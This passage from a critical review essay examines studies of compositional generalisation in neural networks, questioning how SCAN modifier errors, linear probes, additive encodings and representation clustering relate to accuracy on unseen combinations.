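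To make the networks differ, An and Du inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words into the training commands, as in "foo jump bar thrice then look baz". The test commands had none. As the number of meaningless words rose, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A quadratic curve relating accuracy and modifier error had an R² of 0.73, as did a cubic one.

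A quadratic fitted to 16 unrelated points would have an average R² of only about 0.13, so the choice of a curve doesn't explain this result. But the amount of noise is an obvious common cause of both the error and the accuracy. Suppose each noise word lowers accuracy by a third of a point and separately raises the error by 0.0007. The R² would then be 1, even if the error didn't affect accuracy. Anything else that changes steadily with noise, such as the length of the training commands, would predict accuracy just as well. A better test would compare runs with the same amount of noise and different seeds. An and Du trained five such runs at each noise level, but the 0.73 comes from averages across levels.

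A range of five points is also small, and it is unclear what the accuracy figures measure. An and Du describe them as the percentage of output sequences predicted correctly. But networks trained only on single verbs, without the word "then", scored 35–47% on expressions with at least five verbs, and it is hard to see how they could get so many entire sequences right. The figures may instead be the percentage of individual actions predicted correctly, in which case guessing among four actions would score about 25%.

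Two other experiments add little evidence. Going from 1 to 10 layers had almost no effect on accuracy or the errors, which is compatible with a link between them but leaves no variation to correlate. Training on expressions with up to two verbs, rather than single verbs, raised accuracy to 40–60% and cut the modifier error from 0.015–0.018 to 0.005–0.007. That is only one comparison, and An and Du attribute the change to the fact that single verbs can't teach a network what "then" means. The error of 0.005–0.007 is also two to three times the 0.002 from the noise experiment, although the settings appear to be the same when there is no noise.

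### Who computes the target?

A larger problem lies in how An and Du define the encoding of "jump twice". They take the vectors at the positions of "jump" and "twice" and average them. In the version that they use for training, the learned function receives both of these vectors:

$$\text{input} = [h_{\text{jump}};\, h_{\text{twice}}], \qquad \text{target} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{jump}} + h_{\text{twice}})$$

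If the vectors are (4, 2) and (0, 6), the target is (2, 4). A linear function that halves its two inputs and adds them gives the exact target for any two vectors. The error can therefore reach zero for an untrained network, or for one that gets every command wrong. Any error that remains in practice would reflect how well the function was trained and which functions it can represent. A purely bilinear function, for example, can't compute an average, because doubling both inputs would quadruple its output but only double the average.

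The definition given earlier is less trivial, because the function gets only the verb's vector and has to predict the vector for "twice" from the vector for "jump". But this doesn't reward combining the two words either. In a decoder-only model, the vector for "jump" can't depend on a word that comes after it, so the network could only have combined the two words in the vector for "twice". If that vector were the same after every verb, the network would not have combined them at all, but a function that halves the verb's vector and adds a constant would still have zero error.

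For sequences joined by "then", even the definition gives the function both parts, and the target is again their average. This version of the error stayed about the same at every noise level, as one would expect from a measure that any encoder can satisfy.

Neither version corrects for the size of the vectors, so halving every encoding would divide the squared error by four without changing the structure. Andreas's tree reconstruction error has the same weakness when the distance is squared error, but dividing by the total variance, as in an R², fixes this. A fairer target would be a vector that the network itself computes for the whole phrase, such as its encoding at the last word.

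### Training a network to reduce the error

An and Du go further than most researchers by trying to change the encodings. They added the modifier error at layers 2 and 4 of a four-layer network to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{HE}_2 + \text{HE}_4\big)$$

The modifier error was lower (p = 0.00011) and accuracy was higher (p = 0.023) than in ordinary runs with the same seeds and noise levels. The paper concludes that a lower error causes better generalisation.

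The p-value for accuracy depends on assumptions about very few runs. A sign test, which ignores the sizes of the differences, would give p = 0.06 with five seeds even if accuracy had risen for every seed. An and Du show the gain only in a plot, so it is hard to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

It is also unclear how the added loss could have made the encodings more compositional if the function received both vectors, as An and Du's description of the training method says. Once the function had learned to average its inputs, the loss would be close to zero and barely affect the network. Until then, the network might reduce the loss most easily by making its vectors smaller. This would also explain why the error for sequences fell (p = 0.001), although An and Du did not train the networks to reduce that error. Mild pressure towards smaller vectors may well help a network generalise,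 as other penalties on size do.

A control like Hewitt and Liang's would help. A researcher could train the same networks with a target from the wrong command, so that the function has to predict the encoding of "walk twice" from "jump", and train others with a penalty on the length of the vectors. If either change raised accuracy as much as the real target did, the gain would not be due to composition.

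### Decodability in networks that generalise

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, covered a much wider range of accuracy. They used ordinary feedforward networks and tasks without word sequences. Each task is itself a small network whose weights are a mixture of a few modules $\Theta_k$ from a fixed set:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k\, x\Big)$$

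The list $z$ specifies which modules the task uses and how strongly, while $\Omega$ is the same for all tasks. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The network in training receives an input $x$ and a description of $z$, and has to output $f_z(x)$. It is then tested on tasks withheld from training. No two tasks compute the same function, so the design avoids the exact equivalences that Pruthi and colleagues warn about.

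Redhardt and colleagues used 16 modules, with three per task, and described $z$ to the network in six ways. They then trained a linear probe to predict $z$ from the network's third layer and tested it on the withheld tasks. All figures are R² values.

| Description of the task | Probe on the description itself | Probe on the third layer | Network on withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list $z$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
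| $z$ after a fixed rotation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| $z$ scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| $z$ scrambled by shuffling intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| A few examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, a linear probe on the examples predicts the modules worse than always guessing the average, but a linear probe on the third layer predicts them with an R² of 0.90. The linear structure therefore can't have come directly from the input, though in SCAN it could have. An untrained network would still be a useful comparison.

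Redhardt and colleagues also compared networks that generalised to different degrees. In one set of experiments, they varied the share of withheld tasks from 12.5% to 99%, and the probe's score explained 94–100% of the variance in accuracy. In another, they varied network size, and the score explained 84–93%, depending on how they described the tasks.

These correlations are much stronger than An and Du's, but each has a possible common cause. Withholding 99% of the tasks leaves fewer training examples for the network, and also for the probe if it learns from the same tasks. When the network's size is varied instead, the probe's training tasks stay the same, and the correlation is nearly as strong. But a larger network might generalise better and have more linearly decodable representations for independent reasons. Redhardt and colleagues did not edit the third layer to see whether the output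 changed, so their suggestion that generalisation "depends on" linear representations goes beyond the evidence.

They do offer a reason to expect a connection. They prove that a feedforward network can approximate all these tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In the network they construct for the proof, the first layer adds up the modules with the weights in $z$, and later layers multiply the result by $x$. A network that represents $z$ linearly can do this addition in one step. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a solution.

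They also prove that the parts of a task must be decodable if a network generalises. Suppose the network is right on more than $1 - \delta$ of all pairs of task and input, and any two tasks agree on fewer than $1 - 2\sqrt{\delta}$ of inputs. Then some decoder recovers $z$ for at least $1 - \sqrt{\delta}$ of the tasks. With $\delta = 0.01$, if the network is right on more than 99% of pairs and no two tasks agree on 80% or more of inputs, some decoder is right on at least 90% of tasks. One such decoder runs the network on every input and picks the task that best matches its answers. This decoder can be as complex as the network, and it starts from the task description rather than a hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't explain why linear probes succeed.

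Redhardt and colleagues then applied probes to four image generators, using 27 families of prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt." A vision-language model judged whether each picture matched its prompt. Families whose parts were easier to decode from the generator's activations also had more pictures judged correct, with an R² between 0.49 and 0.76. This compares kinds of prompt within one generator rather than different networks. Prompts that name more objects, or rarer ones, could be harder for both the generator and the probe.

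### Decodable parts and wrong answers

One of Redhardt and colleagues' results supports the opposite conclusion. Some networks that received $z$ itself, and so started with a perfectly separated code, still failed on withheld tasks. In those networks, the probe could no longer decode $z$ well from deeper layers.

Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled if it keeps each property separate from the others, for instance in its own coordinate. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, cites several studies for the view that disentanglement doesn't guarantee generalisation, including two by Milton Montero and colleagues from 2020 and 2022. A network may separate shape from colour in the images it trained on but encode a new combination incorrectly. Or it may encode the new combination correctly, but its later layers may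 never have learned to handle it. Redhardt and colleagues' failing networks received input that was already disentangled, so the problem arose after the input.

Experiments by Uselis and colleagues show how much decodability and accuracy on unseen combinations can differ. They trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and the digit it shows. When each property had three values and training paired each value with two of its three possible partners, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. Uselis and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations, although in every data set it dropped by only 3–17% for at least one property.

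After a 95% drop, the network's accuracy is far below the 33% expected from guessing. If red appears only with the digits 1 and 2 in training, red counts as evidence against 0, so the network misclassifies a red 0 more often than it would by guessing. Quadrupling the number of training images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but adding combinations helped and also changed the encodings.

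| Combinations in training | Linear probe trained on all combinations | Form of the encoding | Network on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | entangled | chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | partly additive | 60–80% |
| above 75% | 100% | additive (R² above 0.8) | above 90% on most data sets |

In the middle row, a probe can decode both properties perfectly from encodings on which the network still makes many mistakes. The probe's training data included the combinations missing from the network's training data. The same was true in Yao and Koller's extended split on COGS, where the structure was also decodable but the parser failed. A perfect score from such a probe is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy. The R² of an additive code predicts accuracy better because it keeps rising with accuracy after the probe reaches 100%.

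Uselis and colleagues also prove that an additive code would help. With such a code, a linear classifier's scores on three combinations can determine its score on a fourth, as in the earlier example of addition and XOR. If the parts' vectors are linearly independent apart from one unavoidable overlap, two combinations for each value are enough to learn a classifier that is right on all the others. With ten shapes and ten colours, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80 correctly. The training combinations must link up, however. If shapes 1 and 2 appear only in colours 1 and 2, and all other shapes only in other colours, the scores on familiar combinations don't determine the scores on combinations that mix the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues found experimentally that networks did worse when the training tasks split into disconnected groups like these.

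The share of combinations in training still affects every measurement in the table, so the correlation can't show that additivity improved accuracy. Training many networks on half of the combinations, each with a different seed, would be more informative. If the networks with more additive encodings also scored closer to 80% than to 60%, the amount of training data could not explain the correlation.

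Uselis and colleagues also tested pretrained image models, training probes on some combinations and testing them on others. Probes on the pretrained models always did better than the network trained from scratch. However, the pretrained models may have seen the test combinations before, while that network had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their representations. Uselis and colleagues also estimated a vector for each value from two combinations and used these vectors to classify new images. With this method, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every data set, but no model did so on all of them. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, a difference that a single score for how compositional a model's encodings are would hide.

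### Decodability against clustering in multi-step reasoning

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tracked both decodability and the form of the encoding as a network learned to combine facts. They trained an eight-layer, decoder-only Transformer from scratch on facts such as "Anna, mother → Bea" and "Bea, employer → Cobalt", with arbitrary symbols in place of the names and relations. The network also learned to answer two-step questions such as "Anna, mother, employer" without stating the intermediate answer, Bea.

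Some facts, here called practised facts, appeared in training both alone and inside two-step questions. The others, isolated facts, appeared only alone. The network first memorised its training data, then learned to combine two practised facts in new ways, and much later learned to answer questions in which an isolated fact came before a practised one. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step, much as Lake and Baroni's networks never learned to apply "twice" to "jump".

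Ye and colleagues read the intermediate answer with the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to an earlier encoding and so needs no trained probe. They took the encoding from layer 5 at the position of the first relation. In a variant, they inserted this encoding into another question and ran it through the remaining layers before reading the result. The table gives the percentage of intermediate answers they recovered.

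| Stage | Practised fact, read directly | Isolated fact, read directly | Practised fact, after remaining layers | Isolated fact, after remaining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 92.1 | 67.7 | 97.1 | 83.7 |
| Combines practised facts | 98.8 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Also starts from isolated facts | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The intermediate answer was 92% decodable before the network could combine any facts in new ways. Training on the single fact helps explain this, since it had already taught the network to produce "Bea" at the word "mother". A decoder-only network uses only the current and earlier words, so its encoding at "mother" is the same whether or not "employer" follows.

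Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between practised and isolated facts in the middle stage, although the network could combine only the practised ones. Their figures support this for answers read after the remaining layers (99.9% for practised facts and 98.6% for isolated ones), but not for answers read directly (98.8% and 81.3%). Still, the network fails on questions that need the isolated facts even though 81% of those answers can be read directly, so it must have some problem other than failing to encode them.

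Ye and colleagues think the problem is that the encodings of one answer differ too much from each other. They collected encodings from different questions with the same intermediate answer and measured the cosine between each one and the average $c$ for practised facts:

$$\text{cohesion} = \text{mean}_i\, \cos(h_i^{\text{practised}},\, c), \qquad \text{alignment} = \text{mean}_j\, \cos(h_j^{\text{isolated}},\, c)$$

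Cohesion rose as the network learned to combine practised facts, and alignment rose later, when it began to answer questions that start from an isolated fact.

An answer can be readable but badly aligned. Suppose a network encodes "Bea" as (1, 0) when the answer comes from practised facts and as (1, 3) when it comes from an isolated fact. The cosine between these encodings is only 0.32. If the output layer uses only the first number, it can identify "Bea" equally well from both. But if the layers that carry out the second step subtract the second number from the first, they get 1 from the first encoding and −2 from the other.

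Ye and colleagues call clustering necessary but not sufficient. They have good evidence that it isn't sufficient, because in larger networks and on three-step questions, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy was still rising. It is harder to show that clustering is necessary from curves that rise together, since more training could cause both. They also trained networks on data with 30%, 50% and 80% practised facts, and only the 80% network reached the last stage. This links alignment and accuracy to the same change in the data, but doesn't show that one produces the other.

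They did intervene on the encodings, but to locate the intermediate answer rather than to test clustering. They copied the encoding at "mother" from "Anna, mother, employer" into an unrelated question that ended in, say, "birthplace". If the network then gave Bea's birthplace, a different second step could use the encoding as an intermediate answer. This often succeeded in the middle layers once the network had learned to combine facts, but almost never while it was still memorising.

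So during memorisation the answer was decodable but the swap failed. The encoding may have been the problem, or the later layers may have learned to carry out the second step only for memorised questions. Testing swaps from isolated facts in the middle stage could separate these explanations, because by then the second step worked for practised facts, but Ye and colleagues ran those tests only in the last stage. In the middle stage, a researcher could take the encoding from an isolated fact, move it to the average for practised facts with the same answer, and let the network continue. If the network then answered correctly, the encoding's original position would have been the cause of the failure.
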